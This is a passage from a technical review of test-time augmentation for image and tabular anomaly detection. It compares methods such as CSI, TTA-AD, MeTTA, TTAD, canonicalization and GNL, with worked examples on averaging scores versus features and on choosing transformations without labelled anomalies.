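Without crops, SimCLR is barely better than chance. The two views of a photograph then have the same layout, so the encoder can match them without learning much about the object. CSI loses only 6.3 points and UniCon-HA only 4.6, perhaps because their encoders still have to learn about shape to tell rotations apart.

The rows for negatives are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues attribute the drops to these transformations shifting the distribution less than rotation does, which suggests that each one replaced rotation in the experiment instead of being added to it. The results for grey conversion fit this, since CSI's 88.7% is close to the 88.3% that Tack and colleagues got without any rotated copies. If so, much of the fall from 94.3% comes from losing the rotated negatives. It would also explain why mirrored negatives look so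 harmful here, even though adding mirrored copies to the rotated ones improved DROC.

Both tables are about learned invariance, and neither tests averaging at inference. Every entry comes from a separately trained network, and the scoring changes along with the training. The network trained to notice rotation got 94.3% when scored with CSI's matched sum and rotation classifier. The network trained to ignore rotation got 76.5%, probably when scored with a plain average over views that include random rotations, because Tack and colleagues average over the training transformations unless they note otherwise. Removing crops from training may also have removed them from the test views, but neither paper specifies this.

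Training seems to account for most of the 17.8-point gap between the network trained to ignore rotation and the one trained to detect it, since CSI's more elaborate scoring adds only about 3 points. How much averaging over rotations helped or hurt the network trained to ignore rotation is unknown.

Isolating the effect of averaging would require training one network to be invariant to a transformation and another to be sensitive to it, then scoring both with and without averaging. The FIRM results come closest to this test. Scoring four rotations instead of one helped the network trained with rotated images as negatives and hurt the one trained with outside photographs as negatives.

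### Fifty-six ways to train one network

CSI and UniCon-HA train specifically for detection, but many detectors use an existing ordinary classifier trained for accuracy. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) studied how the classifier's training affects such detectors. The study applied 21 detection methods to each of 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but in different ways. The anomalies came from eight datasets, ranging from objects similar to the ImageNet classes to handwritten digits and synthetic images.

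More accurate classifiers were also better detectors, but only up to a point. Among networks less accurate than the standard one, which gets 76.19%, AUROC tended to rise with accuracy (rank correlation 0.38). Most of these networks had trained on images altered to fool them. Among networks at or above the standard accuracy, there was almost no relationship (rank correlation −0.08). The decline was pronounced for some detection methods and absent for others.

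MixUp and CutMix are two popular kinds of training augmentation that combine images. MixUp blends two images and their labels in the same proportion, and CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another. Both teach the network to give an intermediate answer, whereas identity-preserving augmentation teaches it to ignore the change and distribution-shifting augmentation teaches it to treat the result as abnormal. Krumpl and colleagues found that training with MixUp and CutMix compresses the features and narrows the range of the largest logits, which increases the overlap between inliers and anomalies.

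The type of anomaly explained an estimated 34% of the variation in AUROC, and the particular pairing of network and detection method explained 21%, far more than the network or the method did alone. Without the anomalies most similar to ImageNet, the pairing's share rose to 33%. Many methods did best, or nearly so, with the standard network, which suggests that their designers had tuned them to it. ReAct, for example, clips unusually large activations, and newer training recipes change how large the activations are. GRAM, which uses statistics of the features at many layers, was more stable and lost only 1.7 points on average when the training differed from the standard recipe.

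All these results come from a single centre crop of each test image, so they don't show whether averaging over views would recover any of the losses. But they are a reason not to assume that a gain from averaging will carry over to another network, even one with the same architecture.

### Disagreement as an anomaly score

If a model's scores agree across views only for normal inputs, the disagreement can serve as an anomaly score. He, Teng and Yuan (2022), in *Anomaly Detection with Test Time Augmentation and Consistency Evaluation*, do this with a trained classifier. They observed that its predictions for an image and its augmented copies are more consistent when the image comes from the training distribution. Their detector, TTA-AD, uses that difference to separate inliers from anomalies. In tests with one high-resolution dataset as the normal data and another as the anomalies, it matched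 or outperformed existing classifier-based detectors and took 60% to 90% less time to run.

He and colleagues trace the effect to the "remaining classes", presumably those other than the predicted one. An example shows how these can matter. Suppose a classifier knows cats, dogs and foxes, and gives these probabilities to two photographs and their mirror images:

| Photograph | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
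| Cat | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Cat, mirrored | 90% | 7% | 3% |
| Raccoon | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Raccoon, mirrored | 90% | 2% | 8% |

The largest probability is 90% in every row, so averaging it cannot separate the raccoon from the cat. The squared difference between the two lists of probabilities is 36 times as large for the raccoon (0.0072) as for the cat (0.0002).

Comparing whole datasets is a fairly lenient test, because images from different sources can differ in style and processing as well as content. Tack and colleagues found an extreme example among the small images that researchers often use as anomalies for CIFAR-10. A score based only on how much neighbouring pixels differ reached 95.7% on a standard set of resized scene photographs, but only 44.1% on similar photographs that Tack and colleagues resized correctly. TTA-AD's benchmarks have higher resolution and may not have this flaw,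 but a similar difference in processing could make predictions less consistent for reasons unrelated to image content.

Tack and colleagues also tried a disagreement score, which measures how much the norm of an image's features varies across views. They report in a footnote that this variance works well but the norm itself works better, though they give no numbers. Their plot of the features of 100 CIFAR-10 images and 100 CIFAR-100 images, each in 100 random views, is consistent with this. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the views of each image formed a tight cluster in both sets, slightly tighter for inliers. However, the plot reduces 128 dimensions to two, and Tack and colleagues warn that it doesn't faithfully represent the original distances.

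Inliers also tend to have larger norms, which can make the raw variance of their norms across views larger. If the standard deviation across views is 5% of the average norm, it is 1 for an inlier with an average norm of 20 and 0.5 for an anomaly with an average norm of 10. Dividing the standard deviation by the average norm would remove this effect.

A disagreement score is also useless if the model is exactly invariant, because every input then gets zero. It misses anomalies that look the same in every view, such as a blank grey image. And an invariance learned from normal data may extend to anomalies. For example, an encoder that gives a car and its mirror image the same features may do the same for a frog.

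False alarms are most likely for ambiguous inliers, such as a cat that the classifier almost labels a dog. Krumpl and colleagues found that a related score, the probability of the top class, had an AUROC of 90.7% when the inliers were images the classifier had labelled correctly, but only 67.7% when they were images it had mislabelled. GRAM's AUROC was 89.7% in both cases. They didn't test disagreement between views, but a method that compares a classifier's predictions probably has some of the same trouble.

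Measuring disagreement also takes many views. Suppose the view errors are normally distributed, all inliers have the same variance across views, and all anomalies have twice that variance. Ranking images by their sample variance then gives an AUROC of 66.7% with three views, 74.1% with five and 85.5% with eleven. The first few views usually provide most of the benefit of averaging, but a variance computed from so few is mostly noise.

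### Flipped endoscopy images

Pokhrel, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *TTA-OOD*, applied the same reasoning to images from inside the digestive tract. They expected a flip or a colour change to move the features of healthy images only slightly, because the model had learned from such images, and those of diseased images much further.

Pokhrel and colleagues trained two classifiers, a ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a grid of patches), to recognise three healthy landmarks. Both started from ImageNet weights and reached about 99% accuracy. The test set had 600 healthy images and 5,000 anomalies from five classes: inflamed oesophagus, polyps, ulcerative colitis, and two kinds of image from polyp removal. The researchers combined six existing anomaly scores with seven sets of transformations, made from horizontal flips, vertical flips and colour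 changes.

Transforming the images raised the AUROC in 28 of the 42 combinations with ResNet-18 and lowered it in 13. With the vision transformer, it raised the AUROC in only 16 and lowered it in 26. Horizontal flips helped all six scores on ResNet-18 and hurt all six on the transformer. Most of the changes were smaller than one point, and the paper doesn't report how much the results vary between training runs.

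The FPR95, the share of anomalies missed when 95% of inliers pass, sometimes improved even when AUROC fell. ViM, a score that combines features and logits, was the best of the six on both networks. With both flips and a colour change, its FPR95 on the transformer improved from 26.3% to 20.3%, while its AUROC fell from 93.7% to 92.9%. The transformed images therefore gave better results at the 95% threshold but worse results overall across thresholds. A clinic that needs to accept 95% of healthy images might still prefer them.

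As direct evidence for their explanation, Pokhrel and colleagues report that the two flips raised the average ViM score of the anomalies from 6.70 to 9.41. They don't give the average for healthy images, and if it rose by the same amount, the flips did not widen the gap between the two averages. The average largest logit of the anomalies also rose, from 5.98 to 6.03, but a larger logit normally indicates a more familiar image, so this tiny change would be in the wrong direction.

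It is also unclear whether the experiment involves averaging. The paper defines a transformed image and a score for it, but no step that combines the scores of several views. The published figures may therefore show what happens when one altered copy replaces the original. In that case, measuring the distance between the features of the original and its copy would test the explanation better.

### Averaging features instead of scores

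A detector can also average the features of the views and compute one score from the mean. Ashukha, Atanov and Vetrov (2021), in *Mean Embeddings with Test-Time Data Augmentation for Ensembling of Representations*, call this MeTTA. Averaging features works within a single network because each position in the feature vector responds to the same thing in every view. Features from separately trained networks don't correspond, so averaging them would be meaningless.

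Ashukha and colleagues tested MeTTA on ImageNet classification, not anomaly detection, by training a linear classifier on the features of fixed networks. For a ResNet-50 trained by contrastive learning, accuracy rose from 71.7% with a centre crop to 73.3% with ten views and 73.8% with 32. For a much larger network, 32 views raised accuracy from 79.8% to 80.7%. With 32 views, networks trained with labels gained 1.2 to 1.9 points.

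All of these networks had trained with random crops and similar changes. If they had learned to ignore these changes completely, averaging would have had no effect, so Ashukha and colleagues conclude that the learned invariance is only partial. They suggest that the gains also come from the extra computation per image and from using test views with the same distribution as the training views, unlike a centre crop. Random crops may also include parts of the picture that the centre crop leaves out.

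For anomaly detection, the important difference is how each order of operations treats disagreement. Let $z_1, \dots, z_K$ be the features of $K$ views, let $\bar z$ be their mean, and let

$$V = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\|z_k - \bar z\|^2$$

be their spread. Writing each $z_k$ as $\bar z + (z_k - \bar z)$ and expanding the square gives

$$\|z_k\|^2 = \|\bar z\|^2 + 2\,\bar z^\top(z_k-\bar z) + \|z_k-\bar z\|^2.$$

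The middle term averages to zero, because the deviations from a mean add up to zero. Therefore

$$\|\bar z\|^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\|z_k\|^2 - V.$$

The squared norm of the mean feature equals the mean squared norm minus the spread of the features across views. If a large norm indicates a normal input, as in CSI, averaging the features penalises disagreement between views, while averaging the norms does not. Suppose a car has the features (3, 0) in both views, while a frog has (3, 0) in one view and (0, 3) in the other. The norm is 3 in every view, so averaging the norms gives the car and the frog the same score. The mean features are (3, 0) for the car and (1.5, 1.5) for the frog, with norms of 3 and about 2.1.

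With distances, the effect is reversed. For an anomaly score that measures the squared distance to a fixed centre $c$, as Deep SVDD does, the same expansion gives

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\|z_k - c\|^2 = \|\bar z - c\|^2 + V.$$

Averaging the scores includes the spread between views, but scoring the average feature does not. Suppose the centre is (0, 0) and two views of a frog have features (2, 0) and (−2, 0). Each view's squared distance from the centre is 4, so the average score is 4. The mean feature is at the centre and scores 0, which makes the frog look normal.

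Cosine similarity has the same problem. If one view's feature vector points 60 degrees to the left of a training feature and another's points 60 degrees to the right, each has a cosine similarity of 0.5. If the two vectors are equally long, their mean points in the same direction as the training feature and has a similarity of 1. The disagreement only shortens the mean vector, and cosine similarity ignores length.

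Both reversals occur because a convex function of an average is never larger than the average of the function (Jensen's inequality). Ashukha and colleagues use this inequality to show that ordinary training with augmentation, without any changes, lowers an upper bound on MeTTA's loss. A classifier's cross-entropy loss is a convex function of the features that enter its last layer, so the loss on averaged features is at most the average loss over the views, which this training lowers. For anomaly detection, if the score is a convex function of the features, such as the distance to a centre, averaging the features never gives a higher score than averaging the scores.

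CSI's base score avoids the problem with cosine similarity because it multiplies the similarity by the norm. For a fixed training image $x_m$, the product is

$$\mathrm{sim}(z(x_m), z)\,\|z\| = \frac{z(x_m)^\top z}{\|z(x_m)\|},$$

which is linear in $z$, so averaging before or after gives the same result. In the example with two views at 60 degrees, if both have length 1, the mean has a similarity of 1 but a length of 0.5, and the product is 0.5 either way. The order matters only because CSI then takes the maximum over training images.

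Averaging matters more for the norm alone. The copy of CSI's code described earlier averages the features of ten random views, so the norm of that average is already lower when the views disagree. If Tack and colleagues compared the norm and its variance across views in the same way, this could partly explain why the norm did better.

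## Choosing transformations and weights without labelled anomalies

If a detector trains on images of the digit six and the anomalies are nines, rotated sixes make good virtual outliers because a nine looks much like an upside-down six. Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu (2022), in *Data Augmentation is a Hyperparameter*, tested this case on photographs of house numbers. An autoencoder trained only to copy sixes got an AUROC of 54.9% against nines, while one trained to restore rotated sixes to their original orientation got 90.3%. Averaging the score over half-turns would make nines hard to tell from sixes. But if the anomalies are smudged sixes and the digits can arrive at any angle, averaging over rotations is sensible, and treating rotated sixes as outliers causes false alarms.

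The training set contains the same sixes in both cases, so we can't use it to tell which choice is right. Someone tuning a classifier can keep whichever transformation gives the highest accuracy on labelled validation images. Doing the same for a detector requires labelled anomalies, which are usually unavailable.

### Augmentation as a hyperparameter

Yoo and colleagues argue that the choice of transformation is a *hyperparameter* (a setting chosen before training, such as the number of layers in a network) that can determine whether a self-supervised detector works at all. They object that researchers rarely justify their choice, and that some use different transformations for different datasets within one paper. They think this makes self-supervision look more successful than it is.

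The study tested 13 transformations with three detectors. The first, a denoising autoencoder, learns to rebuild the original image from a transformed copy, and its anomaly score is the reconstruction error. The second, DeepSAD, pulls the features of normal images toward a centre, pushes those of transformed copies away, and scores an image by its distance from the centre. The third is a transformation classifier like Golan and El-Yaniv's, and is the only one that also transforms the test image.

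The detectors faced 420 tasks. In 360 of them, one class of small images was normal and another was anomalous. In the other 60, Yoo and colleagues made the anomalies themselves by erasing a patch of a normal image, flipping it upside down or inverting its colours. These are the transformation classifier's average AUROCs on CIFAR-10:

| Transformation in training | Erased patch | Upside down | Inverted colours | Another class |
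|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Erased patch | 79.7% | 50.3% | 50.8% | 50.5% |
| Upside-down flip | 63.9% | 95.9% | 83.6% | 78.0% |
| Inverted colours | 64.5% | 71.7% | 99.4% | 75.3% |
| Flips, rotations and shifts | 76.0% | 94.4% | 88.1% | 86.3% |

For each kind of artificial anomaly, the best training transformation was the one that had produced the anomalies. A classifier trained on erased patches was no better than chance at finding upside-down images. The other two detectors showed the same pattern.

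Virtual outliers should resemble the expected anomalies, but transformations used for a plain average should preserve whatever would reveal those anomalies. As with the upside-down machine part, averaging any score over an image and its flipped copy would bring the AUROC on the upside-down anomalies to exactly 50%, compared with 95.9% for the matched sum.

The strength of a transformation matters as well as its type. The erased patches in the anomalies were on average about 19% as wide as the image. Training the autoencoder with patches up to 40% as wide as the image improved detection, but patches of 60% or more made detection worse than it was when training without transformations.

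A detector can also do better on average but worse on particular anomalies. With planes as the normal class and rotated planes as virtual outliers, DeepSAD did better on average than Deep SVDD, which uses no virtual outliers. It was better at detecting birds, frogs and deer but worse at detecting cars and trucks, which Deep SVDD had found easily. Yoo and colleagues suggest that cars and trucks are easy because their photographs show the ground, and that rotated planes direct the detector toward other anomalies with sky in the picture.

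The finding about matched transformations is nearly true by construction, and Yoo and colleagues concede that it may look obvious. It is less useful when the anomalies are other classes of object, because nobody can say in advance whether a frog is more like a rotated car or a car with inverted colours. The match between transformation and anomaly also can't be the only factor, because the best of the table's four transformations for detecting other classes depended on the detector. It was the flip for the autoencoder, inverted colours for DeepSAD and the combination for the classifier, although the first two were ahead by less than half a point.

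Still, rotations and flips helped both the autoencoder and DeepSAD the most over the 360 tasks with real classes. The order of the transformations stayed almost the same when the autoencoder tests were repeated with 16 different network settings. Rotation is therefore a reasonable first guess for photographs of objects, but a poor one for small industrial defects. On those, an earlier study that Yoo and colleagues cite got 73.1% with rotation and 90.9% with patches cut from one part of the image and pasted into another.

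### Labels that leak into the tuning

Choosing a transformation by its AUROC on the test set uses the anomaly labels, even if training never does. *Towards Automated Self-Supervised Learning for Truly Unsupervised Graph Anomaly Detection* (Li, Wang and van Leeuwen, 2026) reports that many recent studies of anomalies in graphs, such as unusual accounts in a payment network, choose hyperparameters this way. *Evaluating Anomaly Detection Algorithms* (Klüttermann, Gupta and Müller, 2025) describes biased or neglected tuning as a common problem throughout anomaly detection that inflates results.

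Suppose 13 transformations are equally good, and the measured AUROC of each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point. The one with the highest measured AUROC will then look about 1.7 points better than it is, on average. This inflation is at least as large as many of the gains from averaging in the earlier sections.

One way to avoid labels is to use the unlabelled test data. Yoo and colleagues point out that if the virtual outliers resemble the real anomalies, then the training images and virtual outliers together should resemble the test set, which also mixes normal and anomalous images. They propose measuring the distance between these two sets in the detector's feature space and choosing a transformation that makes this distance small.

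Suppose each image has a single feature. Normal images lie at 0, and the anomalies, which make up half of the test set, lie at 4. If images with erased patches also lie at 4, a training collection made up half of normal images and half of images with erased patches is at distance 0 from the test set. If the second half is instead rotated images, which lie at −6, matching the test set requires moving them from −6 to 0 and the normal images from 0 to 4, an average distance of 5, so the rule correctly picks erased patches.

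But this simple version fails when anomalies are rare. If 1% of the test images are anomalous, the distance is 1.96 for erased patches, 3.04 for rotations, and 0.04 for a transformation that leaves the image unchanged. The rule would choose this last transformation, which is useless.

Later methods use more elaborate measures. *DSV* (Yoo et al., 2023) introduced a validation loss that estimates, without labels, how well a transformation matches the anomalies. The loss has two parts, called discordance and separability. On 21 real tasks, selecting detectors with this loss gave better results than a wide range of other selection methods. *Self-Tuning Self-Supervised Image Anomaly Detection* (2023) describes how to adjust a transformation's settings during training, using unlabelled validation data that contain some anomalies. In the example with erased patches, this method could adjust the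 patch size instead of testing a fixed list of sizes.

Both approaches are better suited to sorting a large batch of unlabelled images than to a new production line that has not yet made a defective part. Both also choose transformations for training, so a low validation loss doesn't show that averaging over the same transformation at test time is safe.

### OOD-ness in CSI

Tack and colleagues choose CSI's distribution-shifting transformation using only normal data. For each candidate, they measure the AUROC with which plain SimCLR separates normal images from transformed copies, and call this the transformation's *OOD-ness*. They then use the transformation with the highest OOD-ness to make virtual outliers.

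On one-class CIFAR-10, where plain SimCLR gets 87.9%, the OOD-ness of six transformations compares with their usefulness as virtual outliers as follows:

| Transformation | OOD-ness | AUROC with virtual outliers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Keeping only edges (Sobel filter) | 69.2% | 88.3% |
| Random noise | 74.4% | 89.3% |
| Blur | 76.0% | 89.2% |
| Blanking out a patch | 79.5% | 88.5% |
| Shuffling the parts of the image | 83.8% | 90.7% |
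| Rotation | 85.2% | 94.3% |

The rule identifies the two best transformations and the worst one, but it ranks those in between incorrectly. It is also a poor guide to the size of the benefit. Rotation's OOD-ness is only 1.4 points higher than shuffling's, but its AUROC is 3.6 points higher.

Choosing the transformation with the highest OOD-ness is not enough, because replacing every photograph with random static would probably score close to 100%, and an encoder could tell static from cars without learning anything about cars. Tack and colleagues therefore also require the transformed images to stay "semantically meaningful", which a person has to judge. This mattered in the experiments with erased patches, where detection got worse when the patch was 90% as wide as the image. The autoencoder's features then separated the altered copies cleanly from the normal images, but also from the real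 anomalies.

The best evidence for the rule is a test on textures, with photographs from the Describable Textures Dataset as the normal data and pictures of textiles as the anomalies. Random noise had a higher OOD-ness than rotation. As the rule predicts, using noisy copies as virtual outliers improved on plain SimCLR, while using rotated copies made detection worse. Someone applying the rule would therefore have avoided rotation without needing any anomalies. But Tack and colleagues tested it on only two kinds of data, and in both cases the anomalies were whole images of something else rather than small defects.

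OOD-ness can also help to choose views for a plain average, but here the preference is reversed, and values near 50% are better. A transformation with such a value leaves normal images looking normal to the detector, so averaging over it should not raise their scores. This criterion would have ruled out the Gaussian noise that greatly worsened the performance of Cohen and colleagues' tabular detector.

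However, OOD-ness measures only how a transformation affects normal data. A crop may leave good parts looking normal but cut the scratch out of a defective one. In the variance model from the section on when averaging helps, OOD-ness can show that a transformation raises the mean score of the inliers, but not how it affects the mean score of the anomalies.

### Learned weights

A detector can weight each view instead of just including or excluding it. Shanmugam and colleagues learn such weights for classification by fitting the combined predictions to labelled images. For example, crops that often cut off a flower's stamen get less weight.

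The variance model shows which part of this needs labels. Let $D_k$ be the gap between the mean scores of anomalies and inliers in view $k$, and let $v_k$ be the variance of the score in that view, the same for both classes. If the scores of different views are independent and normally distributed, the weighted sum has an AUROC of

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sum_k w_k D_k}{\sqrt{2\sum_k w_k^2 v_k}}\right).$$

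By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is highest when each $w_k$ is proportional to $D_k/v_k$. A view therefore gets a high weight if it separates the classes well and its scores vary little. Normal data are enough to estimate $v_k$, but $D_k$ depends on the anomalies.

Choosing weights from the variances alone can make detection worse. Heavy blurring, for example, makes all images look alike, which lowers the variance but also removes most of the signal. Suppose the original image has a gap of 2 and a variance of 1, while a heavily blurred copy has a gap of 0.1 and a variance of 0.1. Weights that minimise the variance of the combined score give the blurred copy ten times the weight of the original.

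| Weights for original and blurred copy | AUROC |
|---|---:|
| Original only | 92.1% |
| Equal | 92.2% |
| Lowest variance (1 to 10) | 73.9% |
| Best, with known gaps (2 to 1) | 92.4% |

Equal weights do almost as well as the best weights here. They can do much worse if many of the views are bad, but they don't give a view more weight for being uninformative.

CSI's weights only partly avoid this problem, since they too don't depend on how informative each rotation is. One could use virtual outliers in place of labelled anomalies and learn weights that separate them from normal images. But this brings back the problem Yoo and colleagues describe, because weights that are good at detecting erased patches may be bad at detecting inverted colours.

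### Synthetic rows for tables

People can look at a mirrored car and judge whether it is still a normal car, but there is no obvious equivalent for a row of blood test results. Methods that work for images also may not work on tables. Mai, Davies and Griffin (2023) questioned whether self-supervised learning helps detect anomalies in tables at all, and tested several training tasks on 26 datasets to find where it falls short.

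TTAD, the method by Cohen and colleagues that outperformed added noise in the earlier section, averages a row's score with the scores of seven new rows made from its ten nearest neighbours. The best version learns the distance used to find these neighbours. First, an isolation forest gives the test rows provisional labels. It splits the data at random places and labels a row as anomalous if a few splits separate it from the others. Then a Siamese network, which passes two rows through identical copies of one network, learns the distance by training on pairs of rows, half with the same provisional label and half with different ones.

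There are two ways to make the new rows. SMOTE, a method for adding examples of a rare class, picks a point on the line between a row $x$ and one of its neighbours $x_k$:

$$x_{\mathrm{new}} = x + \lambda(x_k - x),$$

with $\lambda$ drawn at random between 0 and 1. Suppose a pump has a temperature of 70 degrees and a vibration level of 2, and its neighbour has 60 degrees and a level of 3. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the new row has 67 degrees and a level of 2.3. Cohen and colleagues print the formula with the absolute difference $|x - x_k|$, which would give 73 degrees and move the temperature away from the neighbour's. This is presumably a slip.

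The other way is k-means clustering, which divides the ten neighbours into seven groups and uses the average of each group as a new row. At least four of the groups must contain a single row, so their averages are just copies of existing rows.

Scoring neighbours can pull an anomaly's average score toward those of normal data. Suppose an anomaly scores 0.9 and an unusual inlier scores 0.3. If the seven rows made for the anomaly score 0.1 each, the average of all eight scores is 0.2. If the inlier lies in a sparser region and its seven rows score 0.2 each, its average is about 0.21, so it now ranks as more anomalous. The order changes because the two neighbourhoods have different average scores, and a neighbourhood's average counts seven times as much as the row's own score. If every row's neighbours had the same average score, all the differences between rows would shrink by a factor of eight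 and the order would stay the same.

Neighbours can also move a score in the right direction. When the test data contain many similar anomalies, an anomaly's neighbours will include some of them and raise its average. This may have helped on the satellite data, where 32% of the rows are anomalies and all four versions of TTAD improved the AUROC, by 1.8 to 2.8 points. On the vowels data, where only 3.4% are anomalies, three of the four versions lost at least 5 points. The share of anomalies doesn't explain everything, though, since all four versions also improved detection on the mammography data, where only 2.3% are anomalies.

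Averaged over the eight datasets, the versions compare as follows with scoring each row once:

| Distance | New rows | Mean change in AUROC (points) | Datasets improved | Largest loss (points) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | SMOTE | −1.3 | 5 | 14.8 |
| Ordinary | k-means | +0.6 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Learned | SMOTE | +0.5 | 4 | 5.1 |
| Learned | k-means | +2.0 | 8 | None |

More than half of the best version's total gain comes from one dataset, on yeast proteins. Without it, the mean gain is about one point. The choice of version is also a hyperparameter. The version in the first row of the table made detection worse on average, and finding out that the last row was better required labelled anomalies. The number of neighbours raises the same problem. On the mammography data, all four versions did best with 50 neighbours, but the main results use ten.

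Because TTAD finds neighbours in the test data, a row's score can depend on the other rows in its batch. A bank that checks card payments one at a time would have to rely on earlier payments, and would not benefit from comparing an anomaly with similar ones that arrive later.

### Searching for the most normal version

Other methods avoid weights by choosing one version of each input. Canonicalization, described in the section on invariance, passes only the version with the lowest OOD score to the classifier, so it needs no labelled anomalies.

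In classification, using an out-of-distribution (OOD) score to choose one transformation can work better than averaging over several. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* reports a test on rotated objects pasted onto new backgrounds. A ResNet-50 classified 48.0% of the images correctly without augmentation and 54.9% when its predictions were averaged over 16 rotations. When the best of 17 rotations was chosen instead, accuracy depended on the OOD score. It was 60.7% when the score was the distance to the nearest training features of the predicted class, but 48.3% when the score was based on the logits.

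A lower OOD score doesn't guarantee a better version. On two sets of handwritten characters, one search method found versions with lower average OOD scores, across three kinds of score, than the recommended method did. Yet the classifier recognised fewer characters with those versions, 57.0% compared with 59.9% on one set and 83.0% compared with 88.0% on the other.

In anomaly detection, the search may find a transformation that makes an anomaly look normal. If sixes are normal and the anomaly is a nine, for example, a search over rotations will turn the nine upside down and find a fairly normal six. The classifier's task assumes that rotation never changes what an image shows, which is false for this detector.

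The search can also give an anomaly a lower score than an inlier when no rotation turns the anomaly into a normal image, because the scores of anomalies can vary more between views, as the previous section explained. Suppose the views of an inlier have a mean score of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.25, while those of an anomaly have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.25. Most of the canonicalization experiments use a search budget of 60. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the lowest of 60 is on average about 2.3 standard deviations below the mean, which is −0.58 for the inlier and −0.90 for the anomaly, so the anomaly usually ends up looking more normal.

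Transforming inputs that are already in a normal position can also reduce a classifier's accuracy. The canonicalization paper therefore adds a gate, which runs the search only if the original OOD score is above a threshold $\tau$. If $s$ is the OOD score and $G$ the range of transformations, the score after this step is

$$s_{\mathrm{gate}}(x) = \begin{cases} \min_{g \in G} s(gx) & \text{if } s(x) > \tau,\\ s(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

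Searching over transformations only when the first score exceeds a threshold makes sense before classification, where most high scores are assumed to come from rotated or distorted normal images. For anomaly scoring, this gate would be worse than searching every time, because it lowers only the high scores, including those of true anomalies. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, a normal image of a car scores 0.4 and an anomalous image of a frog scores 0.7, and a search would lower these scores to 0.2 and 0.3. Without the gate, the frog still scores higher than the car. With it, the car keeps its score of 0.4 and the frog drops to 0.3, so the normal image is ranked as more anomalous.

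When a detector uses canonicalization, it is safer to keep the original score and the chosen transformation alongside the new score. For example, an upside-down machine part gets a normal score after the search, but the record also includes the half-turn that produced this score.

### Matching the style of the training data

The other single-version approach changes the look of an image rather than its position. A detector trained on photographs taken in one kind of light may flag every good part when the lighting changes. *Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift* (Cao, Zhu and Pang, 2023) addresses this with GNL, a method that adjusts the features of each test image to resemble those of a randomly chosen normal training image.

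GNL builds on a detector with two networks. A fixed teacher network computes features, and a student network learns to reproduce them for normal images. Large differences between the two indicate an anomaly. At test time, GNL adjusts the teacher's features after each of the first two blocks of layers. It sorts the feature values of the test image and of the training image, and moves each test value toward the training value of the same rank. If $c_{(i)}$ and $r_{(i)}$ are the $i$-th smallest values of the test and training image, the new value is

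$$c'_{(i)} = (1-\alpha)\,c_{(i)} + \alpha\, r_{(i)},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the adjustment.

Suppose a good part normally has the feature values (5, 1, 3), and brighter light changes them to (15, 11, 13). The training image has the values 1, 3 and 5 in some order. With $\alpha = 1$, the largest test value becomes 5, the smallest becomes 1 and the middle one becomes 3, which restores (5, 1, 3). With $\alpha = 0.5$, the result is (10, 6, 8), so half of the change remains.

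The adjustment keeps the order of the values but replaces their sizes, so a defect that changes the order survives. For example, if a scratch turns (5, 1, 3) into (1, 5, 3), the adjusted values are still (1, 5, 3). But a part that is defective because it is too pale might also have the values (15, 11, 13), and with $\alpha = 1$ the adjustment would make it identical to a good part. Cao and colleagues argue that the adjustment barely changes images from the original distribution, because their values already match. This argument covers normal images, but not anomalies whose values are unusual because of the defect itself.

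GNL also trains the student to give similar features to an image and its altered copies. Cao and colleagues made these copies with AugMix, a standard mixture of image changes, but removed shears and shifts because these could turn a normal image into an anomaly. This choice again requires judging which anomalies will occur, since a shift is a defect on a production line where parts must sit in the centre of the tray, but harmless on one where only the surface matters.

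The GNL paper reports that the method beats earlier detectors by more than 10 points of AUROC on images with shifted lighting, backgrounds or style, without losing accuracy on unshifted images. The comparison includes both the special training and the test-time adjustment, so style matching may not account for the whole gain. GNL is less suitable for inspection tasks where defects can look like a change in lighting. For those tasks, it is safer to photograph some good parts under the new lamps and add them to the training data.
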